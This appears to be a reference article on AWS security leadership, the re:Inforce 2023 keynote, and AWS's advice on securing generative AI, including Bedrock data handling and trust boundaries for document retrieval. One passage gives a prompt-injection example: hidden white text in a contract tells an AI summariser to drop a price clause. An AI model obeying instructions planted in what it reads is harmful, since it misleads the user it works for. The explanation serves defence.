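# Stephen Schmidt, the AWS re:Inforce 2023 keynote and the security of generative AI

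## Who spoke at the re:Inforce 2023 keynote

Stephen Schmidt became chief security officer of Amazon in 2022. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, holds a yearly security conference called AWS re:Inforce. AWS announced that Schmidt would take part in the opening keynote of the 2023 conference, on 13 June in Anaheim, California, but he very probably did not speak in it. AWS's own record of the keynote lists three other people: CJ Moses, then AWS's chief information security officer; Becky Weiss, an AWS senior principal engineer; and Debbie Wheeler, chief information security officer of Delta Air Lines.

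In the keynote, Moses talked about generative AI, which is AI that produces text, code, images or other content in answer to a request. Anyone who relies on the announcement could wrongly credit his remarks to Schmidt.

re:Inforce is also easy to confuse with re:Invent, the general conference AWS holds in Las Vegas late each year. re:Inforce is only about security. The Anaheim event lasted two days and had more than 250 sessions.

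### The announcement and the record

In an invitation on the security blog of AWS (2023), Moses told customers that the conference would start with "my keynote" and added, "I'll be joined by Steve Schmidt, Chief Security Officer (CSO) of Amazon". Schmidt was the only guest Moses named. Moses referred to the others as "industry-leading guest speakers", and the post does not mention Weiss or Wheeler.

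In a summary of the event, AWS credited the keynote to Moses, Weiss and Wheeler. The summary was published on 21 July, judging by the date on AWS News' *AWS re:Inforce 2023* (2023), a digest of the same post. This was more than five weeks after the keynote, so AWS's staff were describing a past event rather than a plan.

Schmidt also has no chapter in AWS's video of the keynote and is not mentioned in its description. Moses's chapter starts at one minute, Weiss's at 19:34 and Wheeler's at 42:00. The remaining chapters, from 52:06, cover product launches.

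The chapter list isn't a full record of who was on stage, though, since it omits Moses's return after Wheeler. That return appears in a start-to-finish account of the keynote by Cloud Academy, a training company. The account lists the speakers as Moses, Weiss, Wheeler, then Moses again until the end, and doesn't include Schmidt among them.

Reporters and analysts also named the AWS speakers. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon Web Services beefs up its security offerings* (2023), published on the day of the keynote, covered Weiss and Moses. Teal's *AWS re:Inforce* (2023), a report for the trade site Channel Futures, described a keynote "featuring" the same two, as did S&P Global's *Amazon continues to tackle key cloud security challenges at AWS re:Inforce 2023* (2023), published in August.

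None of these three reports mentions Schmidt, but that alone would be weak evidence that he didn't speak, since they also omit Wheeler, who did. However, a reporter in a hurry is much more likely to skip a customer's guest slot than a talk by Amazon's most senior security executive. We can check this against coverage of the 2022 and 2024 keynotes, where Schmidt spoke.

| Keynote | Speakers |
| --- | --- |
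| July 2022, Boston | Schmidt; Moses; Kurt Kufeld of AWS; Lena Smart of the database company MongoDB |
| June 2023, Anaheim | Moses; Weiss; Wheeler of Delta Air Lines |
| June 2024, Philadelphia | Chris Betz of AWS; Schmidt; Ash Edmondson of the drug company Eli Lilly |

In 2022, the same kinds of source did mention Schmidt. AWS (2022) and S&P Global (2022) both listed Schmidt first among that year's keynote speakers, and CRN's *AWS re:Inforce Keynote* (2022) quoted Schmidt on Russia's war in Ukraine. AWS's chapter list for 2024 has Schmidt as guest speaker at 1:01:10 and the closing at 1:15:50, a gap of nearly fifteen minutes. If Schmidt had given a talk of that length in Anaheim in 2023, at least one of these kinds of source should mention it.

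### What the record leaves open

None of this explains why the programme changed, and AWS's summary doesn't mention a change of speaker. Schmidt may have dropped out after Moses wrote the invitation, or his name may have been left over from the invitation to the 2022 conference. Moses wrote that one too, also on the blog of AWS (2022), and it has nearly the same sentence in the same position, saying that the event "will kick off with my keynote" and that Steve Schmidt will join. Whoever prepared the 2023 post plainly worked from the older one and could have kept the line about Schmidt before the speakers were settled, though this is a guess from the wording.

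The record also doesn't rule out that Schmidt had a very small part in the keynote. A greeting from the front row or a short video clip inside Moses's segment wouldn't get its own chapter, and a reporter might well not mention it.

Schmidt could also have spoken elsewhere at the conference. Besides the keynote, AWS ran "leadership sessions", longer talks by its senior staff. cotalks.dev's *AWS re:Inforce 2023*, an index of conference videos, lists recordings of four of them, on open-source software, zero trust (the practice of checking every access request, wherever it comes from), end-to-end security and changes in regulation. None has generative AI in its title. The index names a speaker only for the keynote, listed as "Keynote with CJ Moses", so it doesn't show who led these sessions.

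The little coverage from outside the main hall features other people. *AWS Re:Inforce 2023 Expo Hall* (Teal, 2023) describes a press briefing at which Moses gave reporters a piece of news left out of the keynote, and an evening of go-kart racing between Moses and the media. TechSpective (2023) interviewed Jenny Brinkley, a director of security at Amazon, who talked mainly about hiring, keeping staff and diversity. Neither piece mentions Schmidt. This is fairly good evidence that Schmidt was not the public face of the event, but only weak evidence that Schmidt stayed away from Anaheim.

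### Schmidt's post and Moses's

Schmidt and Moses had similar titles. Schmidt was AWS's chief information security officer (CISO) for 12 years, according to The Stack, before moving up to the top security job at Amazon in 2022. Moses, who had been his deputy, took over as CISO of AWS, which dates the start of Moses's term to February of that year.

The difference is that Schmidt, as chief security officer (CSO), is responsible for security across all of Amazon, including its shops, devices, film studios and cloud business. According to CRN's *AWS Gets New CISO As Stephen Schmidt Takes Amazon.com Role*, published at the time of the change, Schmidt would report to Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, and join the group of senior executives who meet with Jassy on strategy. Moses would continue to report to Schmidt, as would the CISOs for Amazon's consumer business and its devices.

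Eric Brandwine, an AWS engineer and vice president, said in SiliconANGLE's *Security evolution* (2023) that the result was one security team for the entire company, with a CISO for every major line of business. Project Kuiper, Amazon's satellite internet venture, had its own security team because nobody can physically reach a satellite in orbit to repair it, and every software update has to be sent securely.

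In June 2023 Moses spoke for AWS, whose customers filled the hall, while Schmidt would have spoken for its parent company, Amazon, which is a very large user of AWS's services.

Chris Betz became chief information security officer (CISO) of AWS in August 2023, according to AWS, and Moses became CISO of Amazon in October, according to Cyber Magazine (2023). Schmidt remained Amazon's chief security officer. Both he and Moses had previously been CISO of AWS.

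### How the mistake could arise

Nobody has documented how Schmidt's name became associated with the 2023 keynote. The simplest inference is that it came from the invitation, an official AWS page that names him and that AWS left online without a correction. A reader who finds the invitation and doesn't look for the later summary has no reason to doubt it.

Schmidt's appearances at other re:Inforce conferences would make it easier to credit him with the 2023 keynote by mistake. He gave a keynote address in 2021, as CRN reported, and spoke again in 2022 and 2024, but not in 2023. The job titles could add to the confusion. CRN's article on the reshuffle called Schmidt's new post "CISO" where AWS says "CSO", and in a loosely written report "Amazon's security chief" could mean Schmidt or Moses.

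In November 2023, five months after re:Inforce in Anaheim, Schmidt gave a talk that touched on generative AI at the similarly named AWS conference re:Invent. VentureBeat (2023) called that talk a keynote. In June 2024, Schmidt spoke on securing generative AI in the re:Inforce keynote itself. Someone working from memory could easily confuse any two of these events.

A quotation about generative AI credited to "Schmidt, re:Inforce 2023" needs checking against the recording, because it is most likely either Moses's words from the Anaheim keynote or Schmidt's from a later event.

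### The division of duties in the cloud

Early in the Anaheim keynote, according to Cloud Academy, Moses explained the shared responsibility model, which divides security work between AWS and its customers. AWS secures the buildings, the machines, the network and the software that lets many customers share one machine. Customers secure the data and code they put in the cloud, and the settings that determine who can reach either.

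AWS is at fault if an intruder uses a flaw in its software to get from one customer's rented machine into another's. But if a hospital stores patient records with AWS and sets the folder so that anyone on the internet can open it, the hospital is at fault, because the records would be public even if every AWS machine were working perfectly.

Much of the keynote followed this division. Moses spent part of the opening on AWS's side, including the Nitro System, the technology that runs its customers' virtual machines. S&P Global reported that AWS designed Nitro to protect customers' data from AWS's own employees as well as from users. Weiss then turned to the customers' side and launched Amazon Verified Permissions, a service that lets developers write rules for who may do what inside their own applications.

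How AWS and a customer divide responsibility for security depends on what the customer rents. A company that rents a bare virtual machine has to keep the operating system up to date itself, while a company that rents a finished service leaves that work to AWS. In both cases, the customer remains responsible for its data and for who has access to it. Likewise, a company that uses a generative AI model through AWS doesn't have to guard the machines that run it, but does have to decide which documents its staff may send to the model and who may read the answers.

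### Models, prompts and fine-tuning

Most generative AI products use a foundation model, a large model that its developer has trained on broad data and that others can build applications on. Training means adjusting the model's parameters, the many numbers inside it, until its outputs fit the training data well. Few companies can afford to train one from scratch, so most rent a model from a company that has. AWS announced Amazon Bedrock, a service for renting foundation models, in April 2023. At the time of the keynote, it offered models from Amazon, Anthropic, AI21 Labs and Stability AI.

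A prompt is what the user gives the model, such as a question, an instruction, or a contract with a request to summarise it. The model computes its answer from the prompt and its parameters. Answering does not change the parameters, so a model does not learn a secret just because someone typed it in. However, the company running the model may store the prompt, and what it does with the stored copy depends on its terms.

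Fine-tuning changes an existing model's parameters by training it further on an organisation's own data. An insurer might fine-tune a model on several thousand past claims so that its answers follow the insurer's categories and style. The new version can carry traces of those claims, and anyone with access to it may be able to extract some of them. A security team therefore has to ask who can use a fine-tuned model as well as who can open the files behind it.

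In mid-2023, companies feared that confidential text in employees' prompts would become training data. An employee who pasted source code or a customer list into a public chatbot was only writing a prompt, but some vendors could, under their terms, keep such conversations and train later models on them. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so a company's confidential text could in principle appear in an answer to a stranger, and the company would have no practical way to remove it from the model.

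## What the 2023 keynote said about generative AI and how it was reported

CJ Moses brought up generative AI twice in the Anaheim keynote, in passing in the first minute and again in a short segment near the end. He said that attackers would use it and that defenders should use it too. Most of what AWS said about protecting customers' data came the next day, in a session on Amazon Bedrock.

### Moses's remarks

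According to Cloud Academy, Moses began by describing generative AI as a growing technology that would bring both security problems and new possibilities. After Debbie Wheeler's talk, he listed it first among the areas where AWS was investing to improve security.

S&P Global reported that the keynote touched on hackers using AI to automate phishing and social engineering. Phishing messages trick people into giving up passwords or money, and social engineering is the wider practice of manipulating people to get past security. A convincing message used to take someone time to write, but a language model can write thousands of fluent ones, each tailored to its recipient, for very little money.

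It isn't clear whether Moses said that attackers were already doing this. TechRadar's *AWS launches new security measures in the fight against evolving threats* reports him saying that they had been using generative AI to make their attacks more effective. Cloud Academy reports only that he said there would always be people who tried. Neither these accounts nor S&P Global's include a case or a figure, so he was probably giving a general warning, not reporting attacks that AWS had measured.

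On the defenders' side, Moses called generative AI an "indispensable tool" that could help engineering and operations teams improve security. These reports quote nothing else he said on the subject. TechRadar added that AWS was committed to investing in large language models for this purpose, but that Moses didn't give technical details of the models.

His two examples were Bedrock and CodeWhisperer, an assistant that writes code. S&P Global presented Bedrock's privacy and security controls as an example of how big vendors were responding to the risks, including misuse by hackers. That example doesn't really fit phishing, because the controls protect the data a company gives to a model and don't stop a criminal from writing phishing emails with a different model.

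Mark Ryland, a member of AWS's security team, separated these two problems in AWS's session on Bedrock. One is securing the model as running software, which was the subject of most of the session. The other is misuse, for which Ryland referred the audience back to Moses's keynote. Ryland expected model developers to do their utmost to prevent malicious use, and expected people to keep trying to get around the filters.

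Andrew Kane, who presented the session with Ryland, said that AWS would build filters into Titan, its own family of models, to reject hateful or violent material in fine-tuning data and remove it from answers. The other companies with models on Bedrock were responsible for how their models behaved.

### One customer's data in Bedrock

Kane described Bedrock as "preannounced", and much of the session was in the future tense. The audience heard how the service was supposed to work, when it did not yet have much of a track record.

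Suppose an insurer wants to fine-tune one of Bedrock's models on its past claims. As Kane described it, this would happen as follows:

1. The insurer puts the claims in storage in its own AWS account and asks Bedrock to fine-tune the model.
2. AWS's access-control system checks that whoever sent the request has permission to make it.
3. Bedrock starts a training job in an "escrow account". AWS has one of these for each model provider in each region where it runs data centres, and the provider can't get into it.
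4. The job loads the original model and reads the claims from the insurer's storage. The insurer can make the job come in through its own private network, so that any rule blocking other routes to the claims still applies.
5. Bedrock encrypts the finished model with the insurer's keys and stores it in the escrow account. It doesn't keep a copy of the claims there.

Even with the last step, some information about the claims may leave the insurer's account, because the model may contain traces of them. From then on, the insurer relies on the model's encryption and on the rules about who may use it.

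An employee of the insurer now asks the model to summarise a new claim. The insurer's software sends the prompt to Bedrock over an encrypted connection, and the access-control system checks permission again. Bedrock finds the escrow account that holds the insurer's model, passes the prompt to the model and returns the answer. The escrow account doesn't keep the prompt or the answer.

However, Bedrock does save some prompts elsewhere. If the employee types the question into the test page on AWS's website, Bedrock stores it in an encrypted history so that the employee can edit it later. Only the insurer's account can use this history, and the insurer can delete it.

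The insurer needs a "single-tenant" deployment for this, a copy of the model that only it uses. A customer that doesn't want to fine-tune can use a "multi-tenant" deployment, where many customers send prompts to the same copy. Ryland said sharing was safe because the shared model is in effect read-only, so nothing from one customer can turn up in another's answers. He also expected it to be cheaper and simpler.

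Bedrock would encrypt stored data the same way AWS's other services do. The service encrypts the data with one key, then encrypts that key with a second key that never leaves AWS's key management system. Ryland said that even AWS's most privileged staff can't access the second key. To read the data, Bedrock has to send the key management system a request to unlock the first key, and each request appears in the customer's log. If the customer destroys the second key, every copy of the data becomes unreadable.

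### AWS's promises and the customer's settings

Some of these protections would apply whatever the customer did, and others depended on the customer's choices.

| | What AWS promised | What the customer decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of data | No training of base models on customers' data, and no sharing with model providers or other customers | What to put in prompts and fine-tuning data |
| Encryption | Always on, for both stored data and data in transit | Whether to manage its own keys or let AWS do it |
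| Access | A permission check on every request | Who may use which model |
| Network | An encrypted connection by any route | Whether to allow only private routes |
| Audit | A log of requests to Bedrock | Whether to send the log to its security tools for analysis |

The promise about training was stricter than AWS's usual practice. With some of its older AI services, such as the image-analysis service Rekognition, AWS used customers' data to improve its models unless they opted out. Bedrock would have no such setting, so customers couldn't leave it on by mistake. Ryland called this a strategic decision and said the question came up in every conversation with customers.

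Mistakes in the access rules were a more likely problem. If the insurer let every employee use the model it had trained on claims, Bedrock would encrypt each request but still send the answer to someone who shouldn't have it. The log would record the request, but someone would have to read the log to notice the problem.

Customers also had to trust AWS about part of the arrangement. They could check their own permissions and see when Bedrock used their keys, but they couldn't inspect the escrow accounts. The session's speakers were all AWS employees describing AWS's own service.

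The 2023 promise no longer covers every model on Bedrock. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that to use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, customers had to let AWS send prompts and answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. Securosis, a security research firm, wrote that regulated companies had relied on the promise and that AWS "broke that deal."

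AWS's documentation says that nothing changed for models released before Fable 5. It also says that if a customer has set its account to keep no data, Bedrock blocks requests to any model that requires retention. So AWS doesn't opt customers in without their knowledge. But a setting can now send a customer's prompts to a model provider, which no setting could do in 2023.

According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, for some models AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse and doesn't pass them to outside providers.

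### People and tools in security teams

Moses used to work for the FBI, and he talked about attackers much as an investigator would. "There is always a human behind the keyboard", he said, as quoted by Krista Case, an analyst at the Futurum Group. He meant that you can identify an attacker by understanding why and how they attacked. TechRadar described this as a "threat detection algorithm", which makes it sound like software. None of the reports connects the remark with generative AI, though it fits his warning about phishing, where the attacker's target is a person too.

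Case also pointed out that security teams have too few staff to keep up with new threats. Several of the products in the keynote would save them time, but only some used generative AI.

CodeWhisperer uses generative AI to suggest code when a programmer writes a comment describing what the code should do. If a suggestion is very similar to code in the tool's database, it gives the programmer that code's source and licence. CodeWhisperer also scans code for security flaws, but Ryland said that the scanning used "more traditional" methods, a mixture of machine learning and fixed rules.

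AWS launched Amazon CodeGuru Security in preview at the keynote. The tool checks a program's source code, without running it, for flaws such as passwords written into the code, and offers corrected code for some kinds of flaw. AWS described it as using machine learning, which here means software that has learned from examples to recognise likely faults. AWS didn't call it generative AI, though a tool that suggests corrections may look like it.

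One break-in can set off many separate alerts, and an analyst has to work out which belong together. Finding groups, a feature of Amazon Detective, collects related alerts into a single event using machine learning and graph analysis, the study of how items in a network connect. At the conference, AWS extended the feature to cover alerts about software vulnerabilities. The feature wasn't generative AI either. Detective's generative AI assistant came later, and ITPro's *AWS re:Invent 2023* (2023) listed it among that November's news.

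Ryland was cautious about how far security teams should rely on generative AI. He said that even an error rate of 3 or 5 per cent is a problem if a mistaken change to a firewall rule shuts down a working system. He expected teams to ask models for advice and then have a person decide, at least in the first few years. The coverage of Moses's keynote includes nothing as specific about the technology's limits.

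### How much of the conference was about AI

Generative AI was a minor part of the keynote. AWS's chapter list for the video has no chapter on it, but Cloud Academy's account places the segment between the launch of a programme for partner companies and the launch of CodeGuru Security. Those chapters start at 52:06 and 57:54, so Moses spent less than six minutes on the partner programme and generative AI together, in a keynote of about an hour. In the 2024 list, generative AI runs from 53:45 almost until the closing.

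AWS didn't launch any generative AI products at the conference either. Its summary of the event lists 16 announcements and describes two of them as using machine learning. The words "generative AI" don't appear in the summary.

SiliconANGLE's report gives about the right impression of the keynote. It leads with tools for controlling access and scanning code, and mentions Bedrock and CodeWhisperer in one late paragraph as examples of machine learning. TechRadar gives AI more space, under the heading "AI-powered security", but moves straight from large language models to CodeGuru Security as "one of the new AI tools", so a reader could easily conclude that AWS had launched a generative AI product. S&P Global discusses generative AI in its closing section on the future, which is close to where Moses put it.

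Case's analysis is about the shared responsibility model, which much of the keynote followed, and doesn't discuss generative AI. Its theme comes from another of Moses's lines, "Where you have access, you have responsibility."

Only TechSpective said generative AI "took center stage", and it was writing about the whole conference. It also named security training and diversity as themes. It didn't cite any session or announcement to support its claim about AI, and its one quotation on the subject came from Manoj Nair of the security company Snyk, who saw generative AI as an opportunity to teach customers about their share of the work.

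TechSpective's view has some support, though. Teal, reporting from the exhibition hall, called cloud security perhaps the hottest topic of the moment but conceded that generative AI was hotter. Kane told his audience that every organisation wanted to know how to use generative AI.

By contrast, none of the programme's six tracks was for AI, and of about 60 recorded sessions, only Kane and Ryland's had generative AI in its title. People in Anaheim probably talked about generative AI much more than AWS had planned for, because conferences of this size take months to prepare and ChatGPT had been out for just over six months.

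## Schmidt's own advice, from re:Invent 2023 to the re:Inforce 2024 keynote

On 27 November 2023, five months after re:Inforce 2023, Schmidt gave a re:Invent talk called *Move fast, stay secure*. It was an "innovation talk", which AWS counts separately from keynotes. Schmidt argued that security teams should think about people before technology, and presented generative AI as a tool for those people.

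"Security is a people issue," Schmidt said, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. "Computers don't attack each other." He compared the job to playing dozens or hundreds of chess games at once against opponents with different motives. Schmidt, who used to work on Russian and Chinese counterintelligence at the FBI, later told GeekWire that hackers have the same motives as spies: money, ideology, coercion or ego.

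Moses had made almost the same point in Anaheim with his line about the human behind the keyboard.

Schmidt said AI was already changing Amazon's business, but that skilled engineers still had to make the difficult decisions. The trade magazine BizTech quoted him as saying AI couldn't make them on its own, "no matter what you might hear in marketing somewhere else".

Schmidt said Amazon used large language models to speed up its application security reviews, in which specialists check a piece of software for weaknesses, according to VentureBeat. The models supplied findings and the engineers adapted them. In June 2024 he told GeekWire about another use, explaining a complicated security incident in plain language to a chief executive or finance chief, which he called arguably one of the hardest parts of the job. Neither report has figures on time saved or mistakes made, so it's hard to tell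 how well either use worked.

### Security jobs

In April 2024 Schmidt told Fortune, "I would be astonished if AI drives layoffs in the security industry." Jones (2024), in *Amazon's security chief says he would be 'astonished'...*, reported two reasons. One was a staff shortage. ISC2, a nonprofit that trains security professionals, estimated that companies worldwide needed 4 million more security workers, on top of the 5.5 million they had. The other was that security chiefs at other companies had told Schmidt they weren't planning AI-related cuts either. They expected to get more done with the same people.

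A worldwide shortage of security workers doesn't protect any particular job. Five American security companies had cut a total of 1,880 workers since the previous August, while the industry as a whole was short of people. Most of the companies cited costs, and none blamed AI.

Unal Tatar, who teaches cybersecurity at the State University of New York at Albany, agreed with Schmidt about the short term but told Jones that new graduates may find it harder to get a first job if AI takes over the work of junior analysts. Schmidt's prediction doesn't really address this concern. He said he didn't see AI tools replacing "the really skilled security engineers that I have", but a company could keep all of those engineers while hiring fewer beginners.

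Schmidt expected small and medium-sized businesses to gain the most, since they can't afford a security team like Amazon's. A small company that writes its own software could have an AI tool review the code and suggest fixes.

### Three questions about a company's data

In the re:Invent talk, Schmidt listed three questions that Amazon's security teams used when they considered generative AI for the company's own work. GeekWire published them in more detail in June 2024, from an interview that came out in the week of the re:Inforce keynote:

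1. Where is our data?
2. What happens with my query, and any associated data?
3. Is the output from these models accurate enough?

Suppose an employee of a furniture maker uploads a 40-page contract from a timber supplier to a public chatbot and asks for a one-page summary.

The first question is where the contract goes. The chatbot company now has a copy on its computers, and perhaps so does another company that runs the model. The furniture maker needs to know who can open these copies and how the vendor protects them. Schmidt advised encrypting data in storage and in transit, and giving people and programs only the permissions they need, according to Cybersecurity Dive. With a public chatbot, the furniture maker can do little of this itself and has to rely on the vendor.

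The second question is what the vendor does with the contract afterwards, and with everything else in the conversation. Suppose the employee follows up with "Could we get out of this by March?" That reveals that her company may want to leave, which the contract doesn't show. Schmidt told GeekWire that companies should find out what happens to uploaded files and whether the vendor trains its model on the answers and on users' reactions to them. He had also warned at re:Invent that a long exchange with a chatbot could put a company in breach of its legal obligations.

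The answer to the third question depends on what she does with the summary. If she only uses it to decide which of ten contracts to read first, a small mistake wastes a few minutes. But if the summary gives the notice period as 30 days when it is actually 90, and she relies on it, the company could be tied to the supplier for another year. Schmidt said that the use case determines the risk. His own example was that a company should check that code from a model is well written before putting it into a working system.

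### How much of the system a company controls

Schmidt did speak at re:Inforce 2024, in Philadelphia on 11 June, as a guest in the keynote by AWS's Chris Betz. In an invitation on the AWS security blog, Betz had said that Schmidt would discuss how a strong security culture supports the safe use of generative AI.

The most complete report of the segment is Pluralsight's *How to create a flywheel for generative AI security operations* (2024). Pluralsight, a training company and AWS partner, reports Schmidt's advice without assessing it. The article includes the same three questions and a fourth, about governance, compliance, legal and privacy concerns, controls, resilience and risk management.

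A company can't answer these questions until it knows what kind of system it has. To identify the kind of system, Schmidt used AWS's Generative AI Security Scoping Matrix, which sorts uses of generative AI into five "scopes" according to how much of the model and its data the company owns. Judging by the date on AWS News' *Securing generative AI* (2023), AWS published the matrix on 19 October 2023, before his re:Invent talk.

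The table follows the current version, AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which has the same five scopes.

| Scope | Example | What the company controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Consumer app | An employee uses a public chatbot to get ideas for a marketing campaign | Which services staff may use and what they put in |
| 2. Enterprise app | A scheduling program from another company drafts meeting agendas | The same, plus the contract with the vendor, which may rule out training on its data |
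| 3. Pre-trained model | The company builds a customer-support chatbot on a rented model | The application, its users' permissions and the documents the model receives |
| 4. Fine-tuned model | A hospital trains a rented model further to summarise patient records in the style doctors expect | The same as scope 3, plus the fine-tuning data and access to the new version of the model |
| 5. Self-trained model | A company trains its own model to produce slow-motion video | Everything, including all the training data |

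At scopes 1 and 2, a company uses a finished product, so most of its protection comes from choosing the vendor carefully and reading the terms. From scope 3 onwards, the company builds something itself and has to secure it.

The furniture maker's employee was using a scope 1 service. AWS advises companies to prefer public, non-proprietary data at that scope, because the provider may use what it receives to improve its service. By that standard, she shouldn't have uploaded the contract. The same request could be acceptable in a scope 2 product if the vendor had agreed not to train on customers' files.

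Having more control over a model also means more work. If a company fine-tunes a model on personal data, European privacy law may later require it to delete one person's details. AWS says the only fully effective way to do that is to remove the details from the training data and train a new version, which can be very expensive. It therefore advises keeping personal data out of the model and fetching it when someone asks a question.

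### Trust boundaries when a model fetches documents

Fetching documents in this way is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The application searches a store of documents for material relevant to the question and passes what it finds to the model along with the question. The company can update or delete a document without retraining the model.

However, the application may be able to fetch documents that the user isn't allowed to see. Suppose a company connects a chatbot to all its internal files. These include the staff handbook, which everyone may read, and a plan to close the Leeds office, which only directors may read. An employee in Leeds asks, "Will I still be working here next year?"

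If the application searches with its own permissions, it finds the closure plan, since that is the most relevant document in the store. The model then writes an accurate answer, and the employee learns about the closure. This can happen without a break-in, even if every file is encrypted.

In the keynote, Pluralsight reported, Schmidt advised companies to set "trust boundaries" so that the application carries the right user context and reaches only data the user may see. In this case it would work as follows:

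1. The employee signs in, so the application knows who is asking.
2. The application searches only the documents that this employee has permission to read.
3. It passes the relevant ones, here perhaps a page of the handbook, to the model.
4. The model answers from those. It can't reveal the closure plan, because it never received it.

Documents have to be filtered before they reach the model. A database can show a record to one user and refuse it to another, but foundation models, AWS explains, "have no concept of access control" over the data inside them or the data they receive with a question. If a model is given every document and told to keep the directors' papers secret, it may fail to follow the instruction, or a user may find a wording that gets around it.

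This works only if the permissions are right. If a director saved the closure plan in a folder open to all staff, the application would fetch it for anyone. The mistake might have gone unnoticed for years when staff had to browse folders to find the plan, but a chatbot would find it in seconds.

### Standards, tests and repeated reviews

Schmidt spent much of his segment on how a company should organise this work. He said that people who understand both AI and security are even harder to find than people who understand just one of them. He called it logical for a company to have these experts check every AI project, but said "it doesn't scale" because the experts become a bottleneck and developers start finding ways around them.

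He recommended that the experts build things other teams can use without waiting for them. "They're a gas pedal, not a gate," he said. Pluralsight describes four parts to this:

- Written standards tell developers from the start how to handle confidential data, models and prompts.
- A threat-modelling guide takes them through what could go wrong with their application, such as who might attack it and how, and what to do about each risk.
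- Teams use common internal tools to test how applications respond to awkward prompts, and keep the results in one place where others can learn from them.
- Security reviews continue after the application is in use, with tasks written specifically for AI.

Schmidt called the arrangement a flywheel, a heavy wheel that keeps turning once it has gathered speed. For example, if one team finds a prompt that makes its chatbot reveal customer records, the experts can add that prompt to the shared tests so the next team can fix the fault before release.

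Schmidt's advice on reviews departs most from ordinary practice. A security team normally reviews a program before release, then again when developers change the code significantly. "In AI, the model is the code," Schmidt said. He added that responses change over time as users interact with the model, so "you're never done" with application security reviews.

His explanation is a little loose, because answering questions doesn't by itself change a model's parameters. But an application's answers can change while its code stays the same. The vendor may replace the model with a newer version, the company may add documents to the store, or someone may train the model further on users' reactions. The advice is sound even for a model that never changes, because testers can try only a small fraction of the prompts that people will eventually type, and later tests can find faults that earlier ones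 missed.

Repeated reviews take more of the experts' time, which Schmidt had just said was scarce. Shared tools would save some of that time, and the language models Amazon was already using to speed up its own reviews might too. Pluralsight's report doesn't say how often Amazon repeated a review or how many faults the later reviews found.

### Gaps in the questions

The three questions are a good way to find out whether a company is about to give away its data, but they are less useful against attacks through the model's input.

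Suppose the timber supplier had hidden an instruction in the contract, in white text on a white page, for any AI model to leave the price-rise clause out of its summary. The model receives the employee's request and the contract together as text, and it may follow the supplier's instruction as if it were hers. This attack, called prompt injection, would still work if the vendor stored the contract securely and never trained on it. The question about accuracy might lead someone to check the summary against the contract, but the employee asked for a summary to avoid reading 40 pages.

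Schmidt's advice in the keynote included regular tests for prompt injection and data leaks, and guardrails that filter the model's inputs and outputs. AWS now treats prompt injection as a primary threat and recommends controlling which data reaches the model. Controlling the data limits what an attacker can steal, but it wouldn't help the employee with the misleading summary, who was entitled to see the whole contract.

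The questions are also written for a model whose output a person reads. If the chatbot could send the supplier a notice of cancellation, the furniture maker would need to decide what the chatbot may do and on whose authority. AWS later published a separate matrix for AI agents, which Brown presents in *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* as a framework for securing autonomous systems.

"Accurate enough" is vague too. Schmidt was right that the required accuracy depends on the use, but each company still has to work out its own limit. Mark Ryland's warning in Anaheim about firewall changes had been more specific.

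Amazon also makes money when companies act on this advice, as Jones pointed out. A company that dislikes what it learns about a public chatbot is a likely customer for Bedrock. In the re:Invent talk, Schmidt promoted new generative AI features in several AWS products, including Amazon Inspector and Amazon Detective, according to AWS's *Building a security-first mindset*. He told the audience "Your data is just that, yours" and gave a CodeWhisperer feature as an example. The web page for the scoping matrix also recommends AWS's own products for filtering prompts and checking users' identities.

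That is a reason to be careful about the products, but a weak reason to reject the questions, which a company can ask any vendor, including AWS. It should also ask them more than once, because by 2026 the answer to the second question had changed for some models on Bedrock.

### The response to the 2024 keynote

Reporters paid more attention to Betz than to Schmidt. TechTarget's *AWS touts security culture, AI protections at re:Inforce 2024* (2024) centres on Betz and doesn't mention Schmidt. The reporter read Betz's remarks on security culture as a reference to Microsoft's recent breaches. SC Media's *AWS unveils new AI, workload security features* (2024) is a short summary of TechTarget's report.

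Larry Carvalho, an independent analyst at Robust Cloud, told TechTarget that AWS was right to concentrate on protecting AI data but "could have done even more". He compared AWS's announcements with those of Apple, which had just said it was setting a new standard for privacy. Carvalho was talking about products such as the Nitro System, so he wasn't judging Schmidt's advice, and the article doesn't report what else he wanted AWS to do.

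Ryan Lockard of the consulting firm Deloitte told TechTarget that nearly all his clients were at least exploring generative AI. "Everyone wants to know who has the data and where it's going," he said, which is close to Schmidt's first question. The article also cited an IBM study in which 82 per cent of senior executives said secure and trustworthy AI was important, but only 24 per cent were accounting for it in their generative AI projects.

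## How Schmidt's advice changed as AI agents came into use

In 2025, Stephen Schmidt still talked about AI mainly as a tool for Amazon's security engineers. By April 2026 his main concern was AI agents, systems that take actions such as running code or changing files, because an agent on an employee's computer may be able to do anything that employee can. In December 2026 he recommended mathematical proof as a way to control them.

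### Security reviews and incident response

Schmidt said in 2023 that Amazon used language models in its application security reviews. CyberScoop's *How Amazon Web Services uses AI to be a security 'force multiplier'* (2025), which covers his appearance at the AWS Summit in Washington on 10 June, reports that Amazon trained models on its past reviews so that junior engineers could use what their senior colleagues had learned.

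Runtime's *Amazon CSO Steve Schmidt* goes into more detail. The interview is undated, but it mentions Q Developer, the coding assistant that replaced CodeWhisperer in April 2024, and Schmidt describes agents that fix security problems on their own as the next step. It probably dates from around the first half of 2025, when he was giving other interviewers much the same account.

Schmidt said the training material included software from before and after each review, along with the changes that fixed its flaws. When Amazon gives it a new application, the model flags similar flaws for a person to check. People at Amazon also review code that language models write, and Amazon uses their corrections to train those models.

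Amazon's teams reviewed thousands of applications a month, and these reviews could add months to a project before the company began using the models. In incident response, engineers reconstruct what an intruder did. Schmidt said that comparing the evidence had taken hours by hand and now took minutes. Engineers could also ask about the evidence in plain English. He gave CyberScoop the example of asking for every attempt to break into one version of a database from addresses that a particular group of attackers normally used.

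All of these figures come from Amazon and measure volume and speed. Neither interview includes the number of flaws the models missed or false alarms they raised.

In 2024, Schmidt hadn't really addressed the worry that AI would take the work of junior analysts. He later dismissed it as "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt) and said the models would help beginners become good engineers much sooner. That is a reason for a company to train its beginners with AI, but it doesn't show that the company will hire as many of them.

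### Defenders, attackers and human approval

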